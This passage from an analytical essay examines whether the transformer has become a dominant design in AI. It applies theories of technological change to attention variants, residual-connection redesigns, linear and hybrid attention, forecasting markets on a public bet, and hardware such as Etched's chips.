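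Their figures for the other tests are inconsistent with the average they report. They give losses of 3 to 8 points on each, but the average could fall by 16 only if the others lost nearly 14 points each. Their version of the sigmoid may also have been unusually weak. It divided each score by the length of the text, 1,024 tokens, so no position could pass on more than about a thousandth of its value vector, whereas softmax can pass on nearly all of it. The result is therefore poor evidence against sigmoid attention in general.

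It is still a good example of high pleiotropy in practice. The new mixer was almost as good at predicting ordinary text but much worse at looking up a particular word, so a developer who checked only the loss would have kept it. The same happened to a lesser extent with SSMax, which rescales the attention scores before the softmax. Its loss was 3 per cent higher, and its accuracy fell by 6 points.

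### Results by component

The table sorts the results at 1.2 billion parameters by component. "Better" and "worse" mean a z above 2 or below −2.

| Component | Modifications tested | Better | Within noise | Worse | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −16.1 to +0.9 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 to +0.5 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 to +0.7 |
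| Residual connection | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −6.1 to −0.2 |

Two of these rows fit the pleiotropy matrix. The token mixer has the highest count in the matrix, and changes to attention had both the best and the worst results. The activation function has the lowest count, and all three feed-forward changes, which alter it, were harmless.

Other results fit less well. Seven of the ten attention changes did no harm, so high pleiotropy does not make every change dangerous. Most of those seven kept softmax and adjusted something around it. QK-Norm, for example, normalises queries and keys. But Softpick alters the weights themselves by subtracting the average weight from each one and setting negative results to zero, so weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become about 0.33, 0 and 0. This large change to a core part gave the best score of all.

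The residual connection is the clearest mismatch. Its count in the matrix is only two, yet none of the four changes to it helped. Its role as the interface between blocks explains this better. HybridNorm also fits this explanation, because its feed-forward half normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. Sandwich Norm, a similar design, normalises a block's output before adding it to the stream, rather than the stream itself, and it trained without trouble at 3 billion parameters. This grouping was made after the results were known, so it needs testing on a new set of modifications. For now, it suggests that the number of parts that depend on a component may be a better guide to risk than the number of functions the component affects.

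The sample is also small. If the six harmful changes had been distributed at random among the 19, there would have been about an 11 per cent chance that none of the five feed-forward and normalisation changes was harmful.

### Hyper-connections in large models

The main objection to both studies is that they did not adjust the training recipe for each modification. Engineers developed that recipe for ordinary transformers, so it favours those models. Zhao and colleagues reply that separate tuning would make the comparison unfair in another way, since some designs would get more attention than others. Narang and colleagues did try to improve one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. They tested 25 configurations, and the best reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary model's 2.182.

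A fixed recipe is less of a defect for testing the theory, because Murmann and Frenken's prediction is about core changes made alone, which is what a fixed recipe tests. It cannot show how good a design would be after engineers had adapted everything else to it. Two of the residual designs that failed at Tencent have close relatives in large commercial models, so there is some evidence of how these designs do both with a fixed recipe and after such adaptation.

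One is hyper-connections, which researchers introduced in 2024. An ordinary transformer has one residual stream. Hyper-connections keep several, usually four, and learn how to mix them:

X(ℓ+1) = B X(ℓ) + C F(A X(ℓ))

Here X holds all the streams. A combines them into one input for the block F, C distributes the block's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study from DeepSeek, found that plain hyper-connections improved a 27-billion-parameter model but made its training unstable, with the loss jumping at around step 12,000. Training became unstable because the signal passes through a new B at every block, so small amplifications multiply. A gain of 10 per cent, repeated 84 times, makes a signal about 3,000 times as strong, which is roughly the peak that the researchers measured.

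Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. With two streams, B might have rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Values of 10 and 0 then become 8 and 2, and the total stays at 10. Any product of such matrices has the same property, so the signal cannot grow without limit however many blocks there are. The algorithm satisfies the constraint only approximately, and the peak gain was about 1.6.

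The new connection also required changes outside the network. Xie and colleagues calculate that, without special software, a residual connection with four streams moves about 11 times as much data in and out of memory as one with a single stream. They wrote low-level code that combines several operations, recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, and rearranged the schedule by which processors exchange data. With these changes, mHC added 6.7 per cent to training time. The 27-billion-parameter model with mHC beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, including by 51.0 to 43.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Xie and colleagues report one score per design on each benchmark, without an estimate of noise.

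The Tencent study tested a much simpler version, with one ordinary stream and one slow-moving average of earlier outputs. Zhao and colleagues left out the learned mixing between streams because their shared code did not give the residual connection access to what it needed. In Xie and colleagues' preliminary tests, that mixing accounted for 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027. The Tencent failure is therefore weak evidence against hyper-connections, though it illustrates how hard it is to fit a new residual design into code written for the old one.

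They also credit DeepSeek V3 with an earlier success for hyper-connections, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists mHC among the changes made since V3. DeepSeek used it with four streams in both V4 models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. These models also have new forms of attention and a different optimiser, so they show that mHC works at that size but not how much it contributes. Z.ai has since adopted a four-stream version in GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

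### Attention residuals

Moonshot changed the residual connection in a different way. The running total in an ordinary residual stream grows with depth, so each new output makes up a smaller part of it. Attention residuals replace this total with a weighted average:

h(ℓ) = Σ α(i→ℓ) vᵢ

Here v₀ is the token's first vector and the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier blocks. Each block compares a learned query with normalised versions of those outputs, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into the weights α. A late block can draw mainly on one early block if that helps. When the queries start at zero, all the weights are equal at first. Because each block normalises its input, this equal average has the same effect as the ordinary sum, and the model can move away from that sum gradually.

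Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, tested this on a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. They trained two versions from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary residuals and one with attention residuals. According to Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, the second version matched or beat the first on every reported test. The gains were modest, and the change added an overhead of about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use. To save memory, the team divided the network into about eight groups of blocks, kept ordinary addition within each group, and applied the weights to whole groups. Moonshot then used attention residuals in its much larger Kimi K3.

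At Tencent, attention residuals lowered scores by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 points at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues checked their code line by line against the original paper and ruled out a programming error. Their formula divides each attention score by √d, which is about 45 for the smaller model. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), which follows the original formulation, omits this division, and so does *Depth Memory* (2026). The division makes the weights from the same query more nearly equal, so the model may have been slower to learn which earlier blocks to use. Tencent's model also had no mixture of experts and was trained on about a sixtieth as much text as Moonshot's. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

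### Whether the successes fit the theory

DeepSeek's experience partly supports the claim that core changes need accompanying changes. Plain hyper-connections beat the ordinary design at 27 billion parameters, so the core change was useful by itself, but DeepSeek needed the constraint and the new training software to make it stable and efficient at scale. Murmann and Frenken expected other components of the product to change, but the attention and feed-forward blocks could stay as they were because each block still receives a single vector of the usual length, however many streams there are.

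Moonshot's experience supports the theory less. Chen and colleagues call the grouped version a practical "drop-in replacement" for ordinary residuals, although it too needed new ways of storing and exchanging data. If other developers can adopt it as easily as Moonshot did, then a part that every block depends on is easier to replace than the theory suggests.

A better test would train four models, using the old and the new residual connection, each with and without the accompanying changes. The theory predicts that the new connection will perform badly without those changes and well with them, and that the changes alone will help little. A poor reimplementation could also make the new connection fail on its own, so the inventors of each design should approve the code.

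As Xie and colleagues point out, the residual connection kept its original form for about a decade while the blocks around it changed. Now it is changing too. Successors to both new designs appeared within months. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that mHC's constraint limits what the streams can express, and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary. This renewed variation looks like the start of a technology cycle at the level of the residual connection, within an architecture that is still a transformer.

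### Where gains in efficiency came from

The fixed-recipe studies show how often changes succeed, but a rare core change could still improve performance more than many peripheral ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of past gains. They began with an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

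The first experiments removed or replaced parts of a small transformer, including its activation function, position encoding, normalisation and optimiser. Most of these parts had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the recurrent LSTM with the transformer, predicts a factor of 21.7, but together they gave only 7.9. Peripheral parts therefore interact more than one would expect from a list of separate improvements.

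They then compared the two architectures at several sizes and found that the transformer's lead grew with the amount of computation. Reaching a fairly high loss took the LSTM 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and reaching a lower loss took 29 times as much. A modern transformer and an early one, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Of this, a factor of 352 came from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer. A further factor of 3.7 came from what researchers call Chinchilla scaling, which spends more of the budget on data and less on making the model bigger. Because gains multiply, they measured shares with logarithms:

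log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 0.88

The new architecture accounts for about 72 per cent of the gain that could be explained, and the rebalancing, which does not change any component, for about 16 per cent, making 88 per cent in total. All the other changes, including mixtures of experts, together contribute a factor of about 2.6.

On these figures, one core change contributed far more to pretraining efficiency than all the peripheral ones together. But the factor of 352 is an extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. The total also leaves out better tokenisers and better data, which the researchers considered too uncertain to include. Adding them at the highest values the researchers mention, 1.68 and 3, lowers the share of the two large changes from 88 to 74 per cent. The figure of 22,000 may also be too high. The researchers cite an argument by Whitfill (2025)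 that correcting for bias could reduce it about tenfold.

The transformer introduced attention, residual connections and stacks of feed-forward blocks together, much as Abernathy described a dominant design as a synthesis of features. Its success is evidence for the value of the combination, so it is compatible with the finding that single core changes often fail.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason why the largest gains depended on scale. Computing budgets were growing quickly, so researchers may have looked mainly for algorithms that benefit from more computing. If budgets had stayed flat, researchers might have found more improvements that help small models.

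Pretraining efficiency also leaves out much of what peripheral changes are for, such as the memory that grouped-query attention saves and all gains from post-training. The effects of core and peripheral changes are also hard to separate in recent models, because developers make both at the same time. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot says K3 improved about 2.5 times as much as its predecessor for a given amount of training computation. The company credits this to the combination of attention residuals, a new token mixer, sparser experts, and better data and training recipes, so the figure cannot be divided between core and periphery.

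## Whether change in the parts can end by replacing the whole

Developers have changed nearly every part of the transformer, but most of the models they build are still recognisably transformers. On one account, better parts strengthen the existing design; on the other, they can eventually make a different design the better choice.

In the first account, Murmann and Frenken argue that once an industry has fixed its core components, it widens the design by varying peripheral parts to suit new uses, and deepens it by improving the core components from within. Tractor makers, for example, offered a growing range of performance while the underlying technology became more standardised. Murmann and Frenken count replacing a core component as a change of dominant design. Their model explains why such replacements are hard better than it explains what triggers them.

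Jeffrey Funk, in *Technological Change within Nested Hierarchies*, offers a possible cause. Every design is a compromise, and the best compromise depends on how good and how cheap the components are. As components improve, an earlier design choice may stop making sense, and engineers reopen it. In the integrated circuit, for example, silicon resistors and capacitors were worse than those made from carbon and Mylar, but using silicon let manufacturers put a whole circuit on one chip. As manufacturers learned to make smaller features, the advantage of a single chip came to outweigh the disadvantage of the materials.

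### Funk's history of computing

Funk treated information technology between 1945 and 1995 as a nested hierarchy with four levels: firms' use of computers, the computers themselves, their electronic components, and chip-making equipment. In his account, three new kinds of computer appeared after components developed for other products had improved enough.

| New computer | Component | Earlier market for the component | First users of the computer |
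|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe, early 1950s | Vacuum tube | Radios and televisions | Businesses with punched-card machines |
| Minicomputer, 1960s | Integrated circuit | Missiles and satellites | Scientists and engineers |
| Personal computer, 1970s | Microprocessor | Aviation, medical and test equipment | Individuals and small firms |

A new design can spread before it matches the old one, because its first users want something else. DEC's PDP-8 minicomputer of 1965 handled only 12 bits at a time and had few instructions, but it cost $18,000, a fraction of the price of the smallest IBM System/360 mainframe. Engineering departments could run it themselves instead of sending their work to a central data-processing office.

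Other large changes in components left the computer much as it was. Silicon transistors made mainframes faster, but Funk finds that they led to no new class of computer. Two later kinds of transistor, MOS and CMOS, did not directly lead to one either. So gradual improvement in a part can eventually force a product to change, even though a radical change in a part may only improve the product.

Funk links the minicomputer to integrated circuits, but the first PDP-8 used separate transistors, and DEC brought integrated circuits into the line only in 1968. Some of what he attributes to integrated circuits may therefore be due to transistors.

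In *The Sources and Timing of Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, Funk found a similar pattern in mobile phones. Analogue switches were slow, so most early systems covered a wide area with one transmitter. Digital switches could pass a moving caller from one transmitter to the next, so engineers could divide the area into small cells and reuse the same frequencies. This greatly increased the number of calls a system could carry. Funk did not choose his industries at random, and he gives no rule for predicting when a trade-off will start to favour a different design.

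### Wind turbines and software

Huenteler, Ossenbrink and colleagues (2016), in *How a product's design hierarchy shapes the evolution of technological knowledge*, tested part of the first account on wind turbines from 1973 to 2009. They asked two industry professionals to identify, for each part, which of the qualities buyers care about it affects, and ranked the four main subsystems by the number of qualities affected. The rotor came first, then the power train, the mounting and the grid connection. This count is close to the independent measure of pleiotropy that the theory needs, though the professionals already knew how the industry had developed.

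The researchers then built a network of 11,330 families of related patents, linked by 41,268 citations, and gave more weight to patents that many chains of citations ran through. The table gives each subsystem's peak share of that weight.

| Subsystem | Peak period | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor | 1975–1979 | 77% |
| Power train | 1985–1989 | 91% |
| Grid connection | 2000–2004 | 46% |
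| Mounting | 2005–2009 | 32% |

Inventors mostly moved from the core to the periphery, as Murmann and Frenken would expect. They reached the grid connection before the mounting, probably because the grid connection draws on the same electrical engineering as the power train. More than half of manufacturers had adopted a three-bladed rotor facing the wind by 1986, and this design stayed dominant while the other subsystems changed. Each shift also brought in knowledge from outside the industry, and large electrical companies such as GE and Siemens rose quickly when grid connection became the focus.

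This is good evidence that an industry can keep refining one design for decades. It is not evidence against Funk, because Huenteler and colleagues chose a product whose buyers wanted much the same thing throughout and whose overall design kept developing in one direction. They cite Funk's work on longer-run change but do not study it themselves.

In software, the core itself can shrink. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) examined 1,286 releases of 17 programs. It defined the core as the largest group of files that all depend on one another, directly or through other files. In 67 per cent of releases, this group was much larger than any other and contained more than 6 per cent of the files. Another 25 per cent were borderline cases. Murmann and Frenken define the core by counting functions, but both definitions identify parts that are hard to change alone.

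Programs that did the same job had cores of very different sizes. In the last releases studied, the core contained 26 per cent of the files in the Open Solaris operating system but 7 per cent in Linux. Developers could also reduce the core on purpose. In 1998 Mozilla's programmers redesigned their web browser to make it more modular. The program remained a browser, but its core fell from 680 files to 223, or from 29 to 15 per cent of the total. Only four of the programs had sudden changes in core size, so redesigns of this kind seem to be uncommon.

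A part that is hard to replace today may become easier to replace if developers reorganise the parts around it. Attention is already partly isolated in this way, because the rest of a transformer needs only a vector of the right length from each attention block.

### Linear attention

Attention is the strongest current case for Funk's account. GPT-2 could process at most 1,024 tokens, so storing a key and a value for each one took little memory. Developers now want models to process whole code bases and work for hours as agents, and attention needs more memory and computation with every token. They have two main ways to reduce these demands.

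One is linear attention. In ordinary attention, the weight on an earlier token depends on e raised to the power of q·k, the product of the current query and that token's key. The exponential ties the two together, so the model has to keep every key until it knows the query. Linear attention drops the exponential and uses q·k itself as the weight. The output is then

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

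The part in brackets on the right does not contain the query. The model can add it up as it reads and discard the individual tokens. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It computes a query q, a key k and a value v, as usual.
2. It adds the new pair to a memory matrix of fixed size: new S = old S + vkᵀ.
3. It reads the memory with the query: output = Sq.

Suppose the values are single numbers. The model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1), so its memory is (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. It then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory becomes (11, 15), and the query (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5 because the new key overlaps with (1, 0).

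Newer mixers reduce this interference with the delta rule, which first checks what the memory already returns for the new key and stores only the difference:

new S = old S + β(v − old S k)kᵀ

Here β sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the old memory returns 8.6 for the new key, so with β = 1 the model adds only the missing 1.4. The memory becomes (5.84, 8.12), so the new key returns 10 and the query (1, 0) returns 5.84 instead of 11. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, also lets old entries fade. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each channel of the memory its own fading rate.

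Some interference remains, because keys avoid it completely only when they are at right angles to one another, and a 128-dimensional space has room for at most 128 such keys. A text of 100,000 tokens produces far more keys than that. This interference is the main reason developers keep some layers of full attention.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps the softmax but applies it to fewer tokens. DeepSeek's version, introduced with its V3.2 models in 2025, has three steps:

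1. A small scoring network compares the current token with every earlier one, using short vectors that need little computation.
2. The model selects the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores.
3. It runs ordinary attention on those tokens alone.

With 131,072 tokens of text, step 3 involves one sixty-fourth of the usual comparisons. Step 1 still covers every pair, so the total computation eventually grows quadratically, but from a much lower starting point. The method doesn't reduce the memory needed for keys and values, since a later token may select any of them. In V4, DeepSeek therefore also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. It reported that, with a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10 per cent of its memory for keys and values.

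### What a hybrid saves

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has 48 layers and repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of full attention. Each attention layer stores two sets of keys and values, each 256 numbers long. At two bytes per number, each token takes up

2 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 2,048 bytes, or 2 KiB

in each of those layers, where the first 2 covers keys and values. If all 48 layers used attention, a token would need 96 KiB, and a text of 262,144 tokens would need 24 GiB. With attention in only 12 layers, the same text needs 6 GiB.

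The other 36 layers use 36 MiB in total, however long the text is. Each layer has 32 heads, and each head stores a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, which comes to 1 MiB per layer at two bytes per number. The hybrid therefore saves just under 75 per cent on the long text. With 1,000 tokens it saves about 37 per cent, and with fewer than 512 it uses more memory than full attention would. The hybrid's memory still grows with the text, but at a quarter of the rate of full attention.

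Several other developers have adopted similar designs, and most of the reported gains are for long texts.

| Model | Layers with full attention | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 12 of 48 | Over 10 times the throughput of Qwen3-32B beyond 32,000 tokens |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | About 1 in 4 | Up to 75% less memory for keys and values; up to 6 times the generation speed at a million tokens |
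| Qwen3.5, largest open model (2026) | 15 of 60 | 8.6 times the throughput of Qwen3-Max at 32,000 tokens and 19 times at 256,000 |

The Qwen comparisons mix several changes. Qwen3-Next activates 3 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3-32B activates all 32 billion, so much of the gain has nothing to do with attention. The rise from 8.6 to 19 is more informative, because a token mixer that needs less compute should help more as texts get longer. Moonshot made a cleaner comparison for the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear by training a version with full attention on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. It reported that the hybrid did better overall on both short and long texts. Moonshot then used a hybrid design for the much larger Kimi K3, which suggests that the smaller model's results did not depend on its size.

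These models fit Funk's account in one respect, because longer texts changed the trade-off and developers reopened a choice that had seemed settled since 2017. But so far the result looks more like transistors in a mainframe than like the minicomputer. The mixer has changed radically in most layers, while the feed-forward blocks, the residual stream and the training sequence remain. For a change like the minicomputer, developers would have to reorganise the whole system around the new part, for example by building an agent that carries a 36 MiB memory from job to job for months and never rereads its old texts.

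### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax adopted hybrids early and then gave them up. Its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, had 456 billion parameters and used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. In October 2025, it released M2 with full attention in every layer and published an explanation.

One reason was that the hybrid was clearly worse at larger scale on problems that require several connected steps of reasoning, although it had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests MiniMax used for its earlier model. Simple tests can easily hide small losses in recall. A model that finds the right fact 99 per cent of the time completes a chain of ten lookups about 90 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it still passes most single-lookup tests but completes only about 60 per cent of the chains.

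The other reason was engineering. Linear attention does fewer calculations but often has to wait for data to move in and out of memory, so it saved less in practice than in theory. Its memory matrix was also sensitive to low-precision storage. MiniMax needed new ways to reuse the work done on a shared opening text, and to have a model check several guessed tokens at once. Engineers had already solved these problems for full attention. In Murmann and Frenken's terms, these are the accompanying changes that a new core component requires.

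MiniMax expected efficient attention to become more valuable as texts grew longer, so it did not reject the idea permanently. Its linear layers used an older method without the delta rule, and it kept full attention in one layer of eight instead of one in four, so its experience is stronger evidence against that hybrid than against Kimi Linear or Qwen3.5. The company's view may also have changed, since *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the newer MiniMax-M3 among their competitors.

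### Replacing attention in a finished model

All these developers trained their hybrids from scratch. Researchers have also converted trained transformers into hybrids, and *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites several such projects, including *The Mamba in the Llama*. In October 2025, the company Manifest AI went further by replacing the attention in every layer of Qwen3-14B with a recurrent mixer called power retention. It retrained the result for 60 hours on 32 H100 processors and put the cost of this model, Brumby-14B, at $4,000, or about $2 per processor-hour.

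By the company's own figures, Brumby scored higher than Qwen3-14B on a set of mathematics problems (62 per cent against 54), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (71 against 78), on the harder MMLU-Pro (36 against 55) and on short programming tasks (57 against 75). The extra training may explain the gain in mathematics, so that gain is not good evidence for the mixer.

The $4,000 also excludes the cost of the original model, which Alibaba had pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Manifest AI could spend so little because Brumby kept the feed-forward weights, where a transformer stores much of its knowledge. The experiment shows that attention is separable enough for a small team to remove it and recover a working model, but the new model lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro, which would deter most users. Longer retraining might recover more of that loss but would cost more.

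### When a hybrid stops being a transformer

The outcome of a public bet depends on how people classify such models. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027.

Forecasters favour Frankle, but by very different margins. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the bet, Frankle's probability of winning was 64 per cent in April 2026, up from 56 per cent. One trader sold his bet against Frankle because he expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. A similar question on Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), was at 98 per cent in October 2025, with only 19 forecasters.

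These numbers combine a forecast about technology with a guess about how a judge would read the words. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leading model will be a hybrid, and is certain that it will otherwise be an ordinary transformer. If the trader also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the judge will count a hybrid as "Transformer-like", they should put Frankle's chance at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65 per cent. That is almost exactly the market price, even though this trader is certain that attention will survive.

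On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, traders asked whether Mamba was a transformer. One asked how hybrids such as Jamba would count, and another thought they should qualify if the added parts were not breakthroughs in their own right.

Other markets give an explicit definition. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention layers to do most of the mixing of information between tokens, but counts linear attention. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* starts from multi-head self-attention, as in the original design, and allows certain modifications. The table applies three possible rules to four models. Nobody has ruled on these cases, so the answers are inferences from how each model works.

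| Model | Softmax attention in at least one layer | Softmax attention in most layers | Attention in most layers, counting linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brumby-14B | No | No | Probably |
| Mamba | No | No | Disputed |

The last column is loose enough to include much of what people call post-transformer AI. Linear attention is also a recurrent network, since it updates a fixed-size memory one token at a time, and researchers have shown that a later version of Mamba can take the same mathematical form. If all of these count as transformers, Frankle could hardly lose to anything built at scale so far.

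"Most" of a model can mean most of its layers or most of its computation. Only a quarter of Qwen3-Next's layers use softmax attention, so by layer count it is mostly recurrent. But those attention layers account for a growing share of the computation as the text gets longer. For each new token, the 12 attention layers need about 98,304 multiplications for every token already in the text. The 36 recurrent layers need about 75 million however long the text is, assuming four for each number in their memory. The two totals are equal at 768 tokens. At 262,144 tokens, softmax attention does more than 99 per cent of these calculations, so by computation the model is almost entirely a transformer.

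Murmann and Frenken's theory also leads to two answers. Softmax attention has the highest estimated pleiotropy of any part of a language model, so replacing it in most layers would count as a change of dominant design. But their test for whether two products belong to the same class depends on how the parts work together. A transformer retrieves information from individual earlier tokens, while a recurrent model uses a summary of them. A hybrid does both, so the test doesn't determine which class it belongs to, and the finer description has to specify how many layers of each kind a design has.

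A reasonable judge of the bet would probably count hybrids, because "Transformer-like" is broader than "transformer" and all the leading hybrids keep some softmax attention. Based on the evidence from open models, Frankle is therefore very likely to win. However, the strongest models are closed, and if one of them had dropped attention altogether, Rush could collect only after its developer disclosed this.

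## Which levels hardware, software and interfaces hold in place

Hybrid models run on the same chips as ordinary transformers, and developers sell them through the same services. Chips, software and interfaces can make a design hard to replace, but each depends on only some of the design's features, and a new design that keeps those features avoids most of the difficulty. One can therefore find the level each holds in place by identifying what a new design must share with present models to keep using it.

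### Chips built for matrix multiplication

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hardware first held neural networks back and later helped them succeed. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s and used it to train image networks in 1989, but most of the field took neural networks seriously only decades later. Processors of the time ran instructions one after another and fetched numbers from memory too slowly to train networks with many layers. Engineers designed most of the specialized AI machines of the 1980s for logic programming, which suited the rival symbolic approach.

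Graphics processors changed this by accident. Companies built them for video games, but the chips could also do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Matrix multiplication suits such chips because it reuses each number many times. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 17 million weights. A chip that fetches them to process a single token does one multiplication per weight, but if it processes 500 tokens together, it does 500 per weight. Fetching is slower than multiplying, so chip makers now devote much of a processor to units that multiply whole blocks of numbers.

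A design that needs other kinds of arithmetic pays a penalty. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices ten times as fast as it does anything else, and a new design does 10 per cent of its arithmetic in some other form. It would take

0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

times as long as a design that only multiplies matrices.

Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image model designed to recognise rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. The network repeatedly decides which later units should receive each unit's output, and this step is hard to express as one large multiplication. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on accelerators. This does not show that they would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done there.

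Mamba, a rival architecture, had a milder form of the same problem, and its developers redesigned it to suit the hardware. The first version updated its memory with a method that could not use a chip's matrix units. In 2024 Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced Mamba-2, which does most of this work as matrix multiplication, and reported that its core layer was two to eight times as fast as the first version's.

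These chips therefore protect a level between two of the four candidates, neural networks in general and the transformer. The protected class doesn't cover all neural networks, since capsule networks did poorly on them. But it is much broader than the transformer, because it includes convolutional networks, Mamba-2 and linear attention.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised hardware could entrench transformers and leave alternatives such as text diffusion without efficient machines. Text diffusion is an odd example, because the text diffusion models LLaDA and Mercury are themselves transformers. The warning applies better to AXIOM, which has no large weight matrices to multiply, or to a design that learns as the brain does, through local changes instead of one global update.

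Long chip development times strengthen this preference for the general level. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The investment pays off, Hooker adds, only if customers keep using the chip the same way for more than three years. A company that starts designing in 2026 must therefore guess what people will run between about 2029 and 2032. Hooker calls matrix multiplication "a safe target" for this reason. Each company that designs for it makes matrix-based designs cheaper to run, which gives the next company more reason to design for it too.

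Training software holds gradient descent in place more firmly than the chips do. In the 1980s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages suited to logical rules, while neural network researchers mostly wrote their own low-level code. Today PyTorch and similar programs calculate gradients automatically for any network built from operations they support. A researcher can replace attention without working out a new backward pass by hand, but one who gives up gradients loses the software's most useful feature. The chips would still be useful for a method without gradients such as evolution strategies, which multiply the same matrices as backpropagation.

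### Chips built only for transformers

Etched, a company in San Jose, California, bet on a much more specific level, the transformer. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip with that architecture built into its circuits. Etched said that a Sohu system could process more than 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B, and that it was about ten times faster and cheaper than NVIDIA's next generation of chips. But Sohu could not run convolutional networks, recurrent networks or the protein model AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, so Sohu excluded even some close relatives of the language transformer.

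If developers had bought such chips in large numbers, they would have had a strong reason to keep the transformer, because changing the architecture would have made the chips useless. But Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) attributes the performance of the company's 2026 system to low-voltage arithmetic and to memory shared across many chips, neither of which requires a transformer. AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip* lists Mamba among the models running on the system, alongside DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

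Etched shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026. When it announced the delivery in August, it said its clusters were already running "non-transformer designs" (Etched, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026) describes the change as a pivot towards chips for a variety of architectures. The company now says it no longer etches a model into silicon, according to *Jane Street Leads Etched’s $700 Million Round at a $21 Billion Mark* (2026).

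The evidence for this flexibility still comes mainly from the company. Before the August announcement, the news site Forkast noted that nobody had independently confirmed the claim about Mamba, and still described the chip as a bet on attention. In its published statement, Jane Street praises the chip's precision but does not mention architectures. A chip can also run a design inefficiently, so the useful test would compare its speed on Mamba and on a transformer of the same size.

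Etched's change of direction supports Hooker's argument about timing. The company committed to its original design in 2022 and needed about three years to deliver a rack. In the meantime, mixtures of experts became the usual design, and by late 2026 hybrids made up 28 of the 93 models in Raschka's gallery. A chip fixed to the transformer of 2022 would have reached a market that had partly switched to other designs. But a broader chip also has more potential buyers, which alone may explain the change.

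Etched's clusters run finished models and do not train them by backpropagation. Evolution strategies could in principle train models on such machines, because these methods only require running the model. If such chips become much cheaper than training chips, they could slightly weaken the position of gradient descent.

### What a text interface hides

Most software that uses a language model sends text to a supplier and gets text back. The supplier can replace a transformer with a hybrid, or with a model that has no attention, and the customer's program will still work. In the theory's terms, this text interface is a core component because thousands of applications depend on it, but it lies outside the model. The model is easier to change because the interface stays fixed.

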